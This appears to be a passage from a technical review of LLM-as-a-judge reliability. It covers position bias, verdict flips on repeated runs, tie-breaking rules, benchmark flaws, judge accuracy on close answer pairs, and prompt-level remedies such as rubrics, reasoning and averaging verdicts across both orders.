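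| Judge | MT-Bench: stability | MT-Bench: consistency | MT-Bench: fairness | DevBench: stability | DevBench: consistency | DevBench: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
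| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Llama 4 Scout would have passed a test for position bias on MT-Bench, but on DevBench it picked the second output nearly every time and gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when runs were repeated. GPT-4 very slightly favoured the second output on one benchmark and the first on the other. A model's result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its bias on another. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since forced choices produce more flips than prompts that allow a tie. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two benchmarks allowed ties.

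Shi and colleagues also found that judges with similar consistency and fairness scores often disagreed on individual pairs. At least 80% of the judges gave the same verdict on more than half of the MT-Bench pairs, and most of them failed to agree on fewer than 2%.

### Does a wider quality gap make judges steadier?

The log-odds model predicts that position matters most when two outputs are close in quality, and Shi and colleagues report that pattern for every judge they tested. They also ran a stepwise regression, which adds and removes explanatory variables one at a time and keeps only those that improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The judge, the task and the quality gap all helped explain position bias, but output length added almost nothing.

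Shi and colleagues calculate the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, so their result for it is weaker than it looks. They take a model's win rate against the baseline, counting each tie and each flipped pair as half a win, and define the gap as the win rate's distance from one half. If a judge flips on every pair, the win rate is exactly one half and the gap is zero, however different the two models are. In general, the gap can't be larger than half the position consistency, so a gap of 0.4 requires consistency of at least 80%. Some of the link between the gap and consistency therefore follows from how the gap is defined. The gap also describes two models over a whole set of questions, so it doesn't show how close any one pair of answers was.

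A better test would measure the quality gap independently of the judge. In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) paired conference papers whose peer-review scores differed by more than one standard deviation, partly to avoid position bias. A language model then judged whether one paper was superior in a particular respect, such as theoretical rigour, voting three times with the positions randomised. Its verdicts were 77% consistent across positions, so a wide gap in the reviewers' scores did not make them stable. But two papers with very different overall scores can be similar in rigour, and the model was given only summaries written by GPT-4o. Some of the inconsistency may also be due to chance rather than order.

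Norman and colleagues measured how often swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdicts of 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. It rose from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about 40% lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and these two models also had some of the highest agreement with the JudgeBench labels. This fits the idea that position influences the verdict when a judge can't detect the difference in quality, whether because the difference is small or because the judge is weak.

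### Judges that repeat a biased verdict

A judge that always picks the first output is perfectly repeatable, so a judge can have high repeatability and strong position bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges released up to April 2026 and found two clear cases of this. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, the highest among the judges whose reliability they measured, and a position bias of 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. If every verdict named a winner, a bias of 0.192 would mean that the judge picked the same position in at least 38% of pairs, whichever output was there. Norman and colleagues advise checking that position bias is below 0.10 before reporting a reliability above 0.95.

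At the low end, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a bias of 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.004. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083, so the newest models were not always the least biased. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, including GPT-5.4, so those models might do better or worse with it on.

Again, a judge with low bias on one task can have high bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench in that study, but when it judged summaries in *BayesJudge*, its fitted value was −2.35, the most extreme of the three quoted earlier. The formula in *BayesJudge* doubles this term, so if two summaries were equally good, the first would win about 1% of the verdicts that weren't ties. The corresponding figures are 24% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

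The raw counts point the same way. They leave out ties and pairs on which the judge agreed with itself:

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First position both times | Second position both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three judges ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's replies, so chance is unlikely to explain such lopsided counts.

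### How often verdicts flip on repeated runs

Yagubyan measured repeatability in more depth than most studies, with 50 runs for each of 29 questions. The questions covered ten categories, and each had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The paired answers were close in quality by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, had an average flip rate of 13.6%.

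Few of the questions had flip rates near that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three questions in ten had no flips. But eight of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20% for each judge, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible only because there were three possible verdicts. On that question, the most common verdict came up in 22 of the 50 runs, and the other two made up the remaining 28.

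Yagubyan randomised the order from run to run, so these flip rates combine chance with the effect of position. A judge that always picked the first output would have a flip rate close to 50% under this design, even though its verdict would never change if the order were fixed. GPT-4o-mini gave a majority of its votes to answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. This could reflect a preference for the first position, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote answer A, and Yagubyan notes that it may have been favouring its own output.

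Setting the temperature to 0 lowered the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The verdicts on one question still split evenly over ten runs. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process each request.

### Ties that position creates

A lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable, but it can also increase the effect of position. A deterministic judge always prints the more probable letter, so a moderate bias towards the first output can make it choose that output every time.

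In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran many wordings of a judging prompt, several times with the two outputs in each order. They divided the disagreement among the verdicts into four sources: the wording, the order, the interaction of the two (when the effect of order depends on the wording), and chance. Chance accounted for 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen model and 89% for GPT-OSS, while order was the largest source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

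With few repeats, this kind of breakdown overestimates the effect of wording, because chance makes prompts look different when they aren't. Feng and colleagues showed this with a control in which all the prompts were identical, so the true effect was zero. With two runs per prompt, the usual estimate was 0.041. Their correction, which compares only separate runs with each other, brought it to −0.005.

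When Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the part due to chance fell from 0.354 to 0.006, and the part due to order rose from 0.055 to 0.178. They also grouped the verdicts in fours, with two wordings in both orders, and found that the stronger order effect raised the share of groups that split two against two from 19% to 39%.

Either position or wording can cause such a split. If position decides, all four runs pick the text shown first, so each output gets two votes. If wording decides, the judge picks one output in both orders under one prompt and the other output in both orders under the other prompt. Trying more wordings may break a tie caused by wording, but it will not help if the judge picks the first text under every wording. In five sets of data at temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 even splits, and in 905 of them all four runs picked the text shown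 first. In a later experiment, adding a clause to the prompt that favoured the second position moved the ties towards that position, which is direct evidence that position was causing them. An earlier intervention of this kind had failed to meet the criterion set for it.

A tie of this kind doesn't mean that the judge knows nothing. Feng and colleagues give a model in which a judge is right 60% of the time on average, and the strength of the position effect can vary. At one extreme, the judge is right 60% of the time in either order. At the other, it is always right when the better output comes first and right 20% of the time when it comes second. With two votes in each order, the results are:

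| Judge | Correct majority | Tie | Wrong majority | Accuracy if a coin breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time in both orders | 48% | 35% | 18% | 65% |
| Right 100% and 20% of the time | 36% | 64% | 0% | 68% |

The judge with the strong position bias never reaches a wrong majority, because it always has two correct votes. It looks worse if ties count as failures and slightly better if a coin flip breaks them. The same happened with Qwen. Lowering the temperature changed accuracy by −1.9 points if ties counted as no decision and by +8.0 points if a coin flip broke them. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is. An accuracy figure for a judge that votes in both orders therefore means little without the rule for ties.

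### Tests that hide the bias

A test can hide position bias if the correct output always comes first. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* after review because it had this flaw. A judge that always answered A would have scored 100%. The flaw also inflates the scores of judges with some ability. The position-biased judge in the previous section, which is right on 57.5% of close pairs, would score 88% on such a test.

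The withdrawn version had other faults, including a prompt that reversed the meaning of the answers and so added false disagreement for every judge. While rebuilding the benchmark, Bellibatlu and colleagues found similar new errors. In one, the answers could be predicted from which prompts were paired with which items. Each error had passed every check that wasn't designed to find it. An easy precaution is to score a few trivial rules, such as "always A" and "always the longer one", on any new test set before scoring a judge.

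RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, lists the preferred response first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues had to randomise the positions before using it. They also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the amount expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement between judge and labels, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from how often each gives each answer. If every label is A, a judge that answers A 90% of the time has observed and expected agreement of 90%, so its kappa is zero. Kappa is also zero for any other judge that sometimes answers B, whether the judge is good or bad. With positions randomised, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. A kappa near zero alongside high raw accuracy therefore suggests that the labels may all be in one position.

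Randomising the order prevents this error but can hide a judge's position bias. A judge that always picks the second output will give two systems a win rate of about 50% each, the same result as if the systems were equally good. Pairs with an obvious winner expose the problem, because a working judge should give win rates far from 50% on them.

Najafgholizadeh (2026), in *Train the Sampler You Run*, needed such a check to compare two versions of a text generator that fills in several words at a time. Using fewer steps makes the generator faster but its text worse, and the paper tested whether a fine-tuned version could match the original in half the steps. Two raters, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, preferred the fine-tuned version's text to the original's in 45% of comparisons. Alone, a result so close to 50% could mean that the texts were nearly equal in quality or that the raters could not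 judge them. But when the same raters compared the original's text with text that the original had written in half the steps, the half-step text won only 6–7% of the time, so they could detect a difference in quality when there was one. A third rater, the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, failed a control built into the test.

Soumik measured a position bias of at most 0.04 on identical texts. This doesn't conflict with a bias of 0.19 on MT-Bench answers or with Claude Haiku 4.5's 794 verdict pairs for the second summary, because in those cases the judges compared texts that differed.

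## How accurate off-the-shelf judges are on close pairs

A judge can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires pairs in which the better answer is known. Several test sets use the same method as Singh and colleagues, pairing a right and a wrong answer that one model gave to the same question.

### Right and wrong answers from one model

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built the *JudgeBench* test set from hard questions with known answers, including university-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming contests. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. They expected the resulting pairs to be hard to judge, because a model that can't reliably answer a question will probably also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

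The checking program rejected some correct answers only because of their formatting. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini check every answer too, and discarded any on which the two disagreed. The final set has 350 pairs.

Each judge saw every pair in both orders. It scored a point if it picked the right answer twice, or picked it once and called a tie once. This score is consistent accuracy with a small allowance for ties. Tan and colleagues compare the scores with a guessing rate of 50%, which is too high for this rule. As the previous section showed, a judge that flips a coin for each verdict scores only 25%, and a judge that can't tell which answer is right reaches 50% only if it picks the same answer in both orders.

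GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain prompt, which the paper treats as equivalent to guessing. But its accuracy in a single order could have been between 51% and about 75%, depending on how often it failed by changing its verdict when the order was swapped rather than by choosing the wrong output both times. A second prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two outputs, raised the score to 57%. The table shows several models' scores with that prompt.

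| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 35% | 35% | 34% | 21% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 46% | 45% | 33% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 54% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 66% | 66% | 64% | 64% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63% | 69% | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 83% | 80% | 93% | 73% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 68% | 90% | 88% | 100% | 81% |

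The overall scores have a margin of error of about five points. The coding scores are much less certain because they come from only 42 pairs.

OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, did far better than the other models. Letting o3-mini reason for longer raised its score from 71% to 81%, mostly because it did better on logic puzzles and code. Its score on knowledge questions rose by less than five points, perhaps because longer reasoning can help a model find a faulty step but can't give it a fact it doesn't know.

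These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the best current judges. In the swap tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, which suggests that JudgeBench pairs have become much easier for strong judges.

Overall, a judge's accuracy on the pairs was close to its accuracy when answering the questions itself. GPT-4o answered 55% of the questions correctly and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two figures were less than a point apart. In mathematics, though, all four models in this comparison scored higher at judging than at answering, while in coding the reverse was true. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, so a model that can write a working program may still miss an error in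 a program it is judging.

A pair's difficulty also depends on which model wrote it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the answers instead of GPT-4o, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. The new set had a higher proportion of knowledge questions, but judging by Claude's earlier scores in each subject, that would have lowered its score by less than one percentage point. GPT-4o scored 57% on its own pairs and 54% on Claude's. When a developer has a model choose among its own samples, as Claude did here, a published score on another model's pairs will probably be too optimistic.

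Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They sampled 32 answers to each question from one model, then drew pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. Judges saw each pair once, in a random order, so guessing gives 50%. When prompted to answer the question itself first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 86% of mathematics pairs and 81% of general-knowledge pairs, but on only 63% for graduate-level science, 58% for following precise instructions and 54% for code. A simpler prompt lowered its average over the five subjects from 68% to 59%.

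Always picking the longer answer was right on only 31% of the code pairs, so always picking the shorter one would have been right on about 69%. That is well above the scores of Claude and the other off-the-shelf judges in the comparison. Their scores on code show that they could detect little, even though half of the answers contained a real fault.

### One wrong word

Two answers sampled from one model can follow quite different lines of reasoning. Inserting an error into a finished answer produces a pair with much closer wording. For the factual questions in *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o insert false statements into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled right and wrong answers from GPT-4o, as JudgeBench does.

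In one example, two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat differ by one word. The correct one describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the other replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct description 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47. If these scores are log-odds, the model preferred the correct description with a probability of just over 50%. A longer description with the same error scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

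RM-Bench tests this effect of style. Each answer comes in a short version, a long version, and a long version with markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. In three the styles match, in three the correct answer is more elaborate, and in three the wrong answer is more elaborate.

The tests covered nearly 40 reward models, so the results are only indirect evidence about off-the-shelf judges. The model with the highest average accuracy, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, was right on 74.7% of pairs when the styles matched, 89.0% when the correct answer was more elaborate, and 46.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

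The log-odds model fits these three figures well. The matched pairs correspond to a perceived difference, $d$, of about 1.1. An advantage in style raises $d$ by about 1.0, and a disadvantage lowers it by about 1.2. Style therefore acts much as position does, though swapping the order of the answers can't cancel it. The direction of the style effect also varies between models. SOLAR, a chat model, was right on 57.5% of pairs when the correct answer was more elaborate and on 69.4% when the wrong answer was, so it apparently preferred short answers.

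The 70.1% average for Skywork's model overstates its accuracy on close pairs. Safety questions, on which the model scored 95.7%, carry a quarter of the weight, and their pairs are not close because one response refuses the request and the other complies. The model averaged 61.5% on the other three subjects, with 69.5% on factual questions, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tested much newer off-the-shelf judges on near-duplicate pairs. They studied a Mandarin construction that means "not X, but Y", which language models use far more often than people do. They took about 300 model-written answers that contained it and made copies that kept Y but dropped the rejection of X. In some answers the context gave a reason to reject X, while in others nobody had suggested X, so rejecting it served no purpose. A judge sensitive to this difference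 would favour the original less often when the rejection was pointless.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured the original about equally whether or not the context called for the construction. On a scale from 0 (strong preference for the copy) to 1 (strong preference for the original), with 0.5 as a tie, it averaged 0.632 when the context called for the construction and 0.630 when it didn't. A judge would average about 0.63 if it weakly preferred the original in half of its verdicts and called a tie in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to neutral, averaging 0.519 when the context didn't call for the construction, and the context made no clear difference to its preferences either. In one case, a judge remarked that the original sentence was slightly odd in its logic, then preferred it because it read smoothly.

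Both judges saw every pair in both orders, so position can't explain the averages. But no answer key exists for these pairs, so the averages measure preference, not accuracy. The division into useful and pointless rejections is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 itself produced the labels, which the researchers then audited, and two human annotators agreed on the main category in only 77% of a sample of 100. Noise in the labels could hide a modest sensitivity to context, but it doesn't affect the finding that Claude favoured the construction overall.

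### Answers of similar quality

When neither answer contains a clear error, reliable labels are hard to get. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* does without them by checking whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models ranging in ability from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders and may call a tie.

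The hard answers do seem closer in quality. A reward model's scores varied less among them, and human annotators took 10.4 minutes per pair, compared with 7.3 in the easy version.

The table shows the share of pairs on which the verdict changed after a swap, which is one minus position consistency.

| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
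| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Every judge changed its verdict more often on the hard version, and most of the stronger ones did so roughly three times as often. A judge choosing at random among A, B and a tie would change its verdict on 67% of pairs. According to the paper's abstract, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inconsistent in "nearly a quarter" of difficult cases. That fits Gemini but not GPT-5-Chat, whose rate is well over 40%. GPT-5-Chat's rate ranged from 29% on mathematics and safety to 57% on following precise instructions and 58% on a category called "Focus".

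The judges ran at their default temperatures, so some of these changes are due to chance rather than to order. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the hard answers probably matters little, since the rate for one judge moved only from 38.8% to 38.6% when a Qwen model wrote them instead.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a perfect score. But SAGE's second measure puts an upper limit on accuracy. It counts how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change for them all to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. In the hard version, the average was 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7 for GPT-5-Chat. If the answers have a true ranking, each judge must have made at least that many errors on average, so at most 86% of Gemini's verdicts and 78% of GPT-5-Chat's could have been correct, and possibly far fewer.

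Most of those errors come from swapping the order of the two outputs. Each pair whose verdict changes with the order needs at least one correction, and these corrections account for 3.75 of Gemini's 4.1 and 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's 6.7. Cycles of preference add little to the count, but some may be hidden, because correcting a flipped pair can also remove a cycle, depending on which verdict is changed.

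The paper also compared 13 judges' inconsistency with their error rates on labelled answers to most of the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.89, so the more consistent judges were usually more accurate. But the judges range widely in ability, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes a high correlation easy to get. The result doesn't show that consistency can identify the more accurate of two judges of similar strength.

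The human figures come from 20 graduate-level annotators and 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders of each pair, so the 33.2% figure includes disagreement between people as well as any effect of position. The test compares Gemini 2.5 Pro only with itself, so the human figure doesn't show that the model is more consistent than a person. It does show that educated people often disagree about pairs like these, so a single person's label would be weak evidence of which answer is better.

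### Accuracy as the gap widens

Landesberg's study of best-of-n selection has labels for the size of the quality gap between two answers, so it can relate accuracy directly to that gap. When GPT-5 had scored two answers separately and given them the same score, direct comparison picked the better one 66.3% of the time if the gap was small and 94.1% if it was large. Assuming no position bias, these rates correspond to perceived differences of about 0.7 and 2.8, close to the 0.5 and 3 in the earlier example of a close pair and an easy one.

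The study's reference labels, called "oracle" labels, are scores between 0 and 1 that came with the data, and Landesberg takes them as given. They may come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which also covered about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. The oracle in that paper cost 16 times as much as the judge. Human raters would normally cost far more, so the oracle may have been a stronger model. If so, the 66.3% figure measures agreement between two models, and some of the disagreements on small gaps could be the oracle's errors.

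The same data show why a judge can look adequate in testing but be of little use for best-of-n selection. GPT-5's separate scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 across all answers but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation was between prompts, since some prompts led to better answers from every system. A judge can detect these differences between prompts without being able to rank the answers to any one prompt.

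Landesberg measures the practical effect with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}.$$

A recovery rate of 0% means the judge does no better than a random choice, and 100% means it always finds the best answer. With four candidates per prompt, GPT-5's separate scores recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. The highest-scored candidate was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. In a separate test with two candidates, direct comparison raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 500 of that test's pairs, one answer was deliberately unhelpful, so both figures are higher than they would be on close pairs alone.

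### Contradictions that look like ties

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined quality gaps in another setting, the relevance of passages to a search query. Trained assessors had graded each passage from 0 to 3. For each query, Yu and colleagues sorted the passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, then had four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters compare passages from different groups, showing each pair in both orders.

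The models picked the better passage in both orders on 50–61% of pairs and the worse one in both orders on 4–10%. On nearly all the others, they changed their verdict when the passages were swapped. (The paper reports such changes on 23.8% of pairs for one model and data set, but the other figures in that row leave 29.8%, so 23.8% is probably a misprint.) The models changed their verdict more often when the two passages' grades were closer, but they did so on nearly a third of pairs even when one passage was among the best for the query and the other was unacceptable.

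Yu and colleagues call these flips "ties", though the models had no option to declare a tie. On about 75% of the flipped pairs, the model gave its choice a probability above 95% in both orders. In the log-odds model, that requires a position term of at least 2.9 in either direction, but the perceived difference in relevance doesn't have to be zero. For example, a position term of 4 and a perceived difference of 1 would give the first passage a probability of about 99% in one order and 95% in the other. At least for those pairs, strong position bias is therefore a better explanation than a failure to see any difference in relevance, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret the flips.

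When a judge picked the same output in both orders, it was right 85–93% of the time. That accuracy is high for such small models, but it applies to only 55–70% of the pairs, presumably the easier ones.

### Whether wording or quality makes a pair hard

Most of these tests vary wording and quality together. Six answers from one model, as in SAGE's hard version, are probably closer in both than answers from six different models. The rise in inconsistency could therefore come from the closer wording, the closer quality, or both.

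Frick and colleagues have some evidence that similar responses aren't much harder to judge. Besides their pairs with known answers, they collected 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena and reported how often judges agreed with the voters, overall and on a subset of similar responses.

| Judge | Prompt | All pairs | Similar responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Own answer first | 67.7% | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Own answer first | 67.3% | 67.1% |
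| GPT-4o-mini | Own answer first | 66.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | Simpler | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Simpler | 62.8% | 60.6% |

The judges lost half a point or less on similar responses with the better prompt and about two points with the simpler one. Label noise makes real differences look smaller, but not by enough to explain losses this small. If only 70% of the votes were correct, a measured loss of half a point would correspond to a real loss of just over one point.

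The length of the preferred answer mattered much more in the same votes. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, GPT-4o's agreement with them fell from 67.7% to 52.7%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 64.3% to 45.3%. Both judges used the prompt that asks them to write their own answer first.

The figures for all pairs include the similar ones, so the contrast with dissimilar pairs must be somewhat larger than the table shows. The accuracy figures also leave out every pair that voters called a tie, which would have removed many of the pairs closest in quality. The judges were nearly as accurate as usual on similar responses, but they were tested only on those between which a person could still choose.

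*RM-Bench* comes closer to separating the two causes because it rewrites the same right and wrong answers in different styles. Skywork's model was right on 74.7% of pairs with matching styles. It averaged 67.8% on pairs with different styles, because it lost more accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer than it gained when style favoured the right one. The same is true of all 20 reward models whose scores the paper lists. Matching styles therefore made the pairs easier on average. This is consistent with the Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, where people chose more decisively between similar answers.

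JudgeBench also provides evidence against wording as the main cause. Each of its pairs contains a correct and an incorrect answer written in a similar style. Judges' scores ranged from 33% to 81%, depending largely on whether the judge could solve the problems. All the judges saw the same wording, but they differed in how much of the quality gap they could perceive.

A more direct test would plant an error in one answer and then paraphrase one of the two, so that the wording diverges but the error remains. If accuracy didn't change, overlap in wording would not be the cause of the difficulty. RM-Bench comes closest, but its rewrites also change length and formatting, and it tested reward models rather than off-the-shelf judges. For now, the evidence suggests that close pairs are hard mainly because the perceived difference in quality is small. A developer who wants to know which verdicts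 to distrust will probably learn more from swapping the order of the outputs than from measuring how much text they share.

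## Improving verdicts without training

A developer can often get better verdicts from an off-the-shelf judge by changing the prompt, asking more than once or adding more judges. Some of these remedies cancel the effect of the order in which the outputs appear, some average out random variation, and some help the judge detect a difference it would otherwise miss. Only the last kind helps when the judge detects no difference between the outputs or tends to pick the wrong one.

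The table lists the remedies roughly in order of increasing compute. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the compute used by the first three on a small model.

| Remedy | Cost relative to one plain call | Removes the position effect? | Reduces random variation? | Adds information about the pair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 1.3 | No | Somewhat, by fixing the criteria | If it covers points the judge would miss |
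| Reference answer | 1.4, plus writing the answer | No | No | Yes |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1.8 | Partly, in some models | Not reliably | Yes |
| Both orders | 2 | Yes | Slightly | No |
| Repeats in one order | 1 per repeat | No | Yes | No |
| Repeats in both orders | 2 per repeat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel of different judges | At least 1 per judge | Only if their biases differ | Yes | If their errors differ |

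### Rubrics, reference answers and reasoning

Jayarao and colleagues tested three Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, showing each pair in both orders. These models can answer directly or reason in writing first. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories.

| Method | Accuracy | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | 1.0 |
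| Several direct verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Combining several verdicts tripled the compute and gained less than a point, so random variation was not this judge's main source of error. Reasoning gained more than ten points for less than twice the compute and raised position consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. The reference answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, so using them partly relies on that model's knowledge.

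Rubrics did best on safety questions, with 95.3% accuracy against 87.7% for reasoning. The researchers wrote separate rubrics for each part of the benchmark, and the safety ones described what a good refusal looks like. A judge can't work out a policy like that by thinking longer. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by about 19 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning questions. But it made little difference on safety and on the harder chat questions, where accuracy stayed below 50%.

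Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked judges for a brief explanation before the verdict. On RewardBench, this raised the pairwise accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.6% to 74.2% but lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. It also made severe position bias more common. Once a model has written an explanation that favours one answer, its verdict is nearly certain to favour that answer too, even if the model could easily have written an explanation favouring the other.

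The two studies tested different kinds of reasoning, which may explain the conflict. Qwen 3 has a built-in reasoning mode, while Wang and colleagues prompted ordinary chat models for short explanations. The large gains that Tan and colleagues measured on JudgeBench also came from models trained to reason at length.

A rubric can also stop a judge from changing its criteria between pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, the judge wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs of answers. Using the rubric reduced how often swapping the order of two answers changed the verdict by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that didn't fit a single ranking fell by 11.0%. These are relative reductions, so a judge that changed its verdict on 40% of pairs would still do so on about 34%. The verdicts could still be wrong, because a judge could apply a bad rubric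 consistently.

### Using both orders

Swapping the outputs gives two verdicts, and a developer has to decide what to do when they disagree. In the earlier example of a close pair, with a perceived difference of $d = 0.5$ and a position term of $b = 1.5$, the judge is right 88% of the time when the better output comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second.

One option is to count disagreement between the two verdicts as a tie. The judge then picks the better output 24% of the time and the worse one 9% of the time, and ties the remaining 68%. When it picks a winner, it is right 73% of the time. Another option is to settle disagreements with a coin flip. Accuracy is then 57.5%, the same as with one call in a random order. The second call therefore identifies unstable verdicts but doesn't make the final choices more accurate.

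The third option is to average the probabilities of the verdict tokens across the two orders before choosing a winner. In the example, the average always favours the better output, so two calls are enough. Wang and colleagues compared this method with choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two, using Llama 3.1 8B, with ties allowed and worth half a point. Combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench and 57.5% on MT-Bench, while averaging the probabilities first gave 73.1% and 78.1%. Both methods pick the same winner when the two orders agree, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the verdicts differed.

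Taking the mean of a judge's possible verdicts or scores, weighted by their probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely one in 92 of 120 comparisons. These covered four judges and both pairwise and pointwise judging. Much of the pointwise gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, the most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean was 72% accurate on those pairs.

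Averaging helps less when a judge is already consistent. With a two-option prompt and no explanation, it raised Llama's RewardBench accuracy from 58.9% to 68.6%, but GPT-4o's only from 89.7% to 90.5%. It also requires access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Asking the judge for an explanation makes those probabilities less informative because it pushes them towards 0 or 1.

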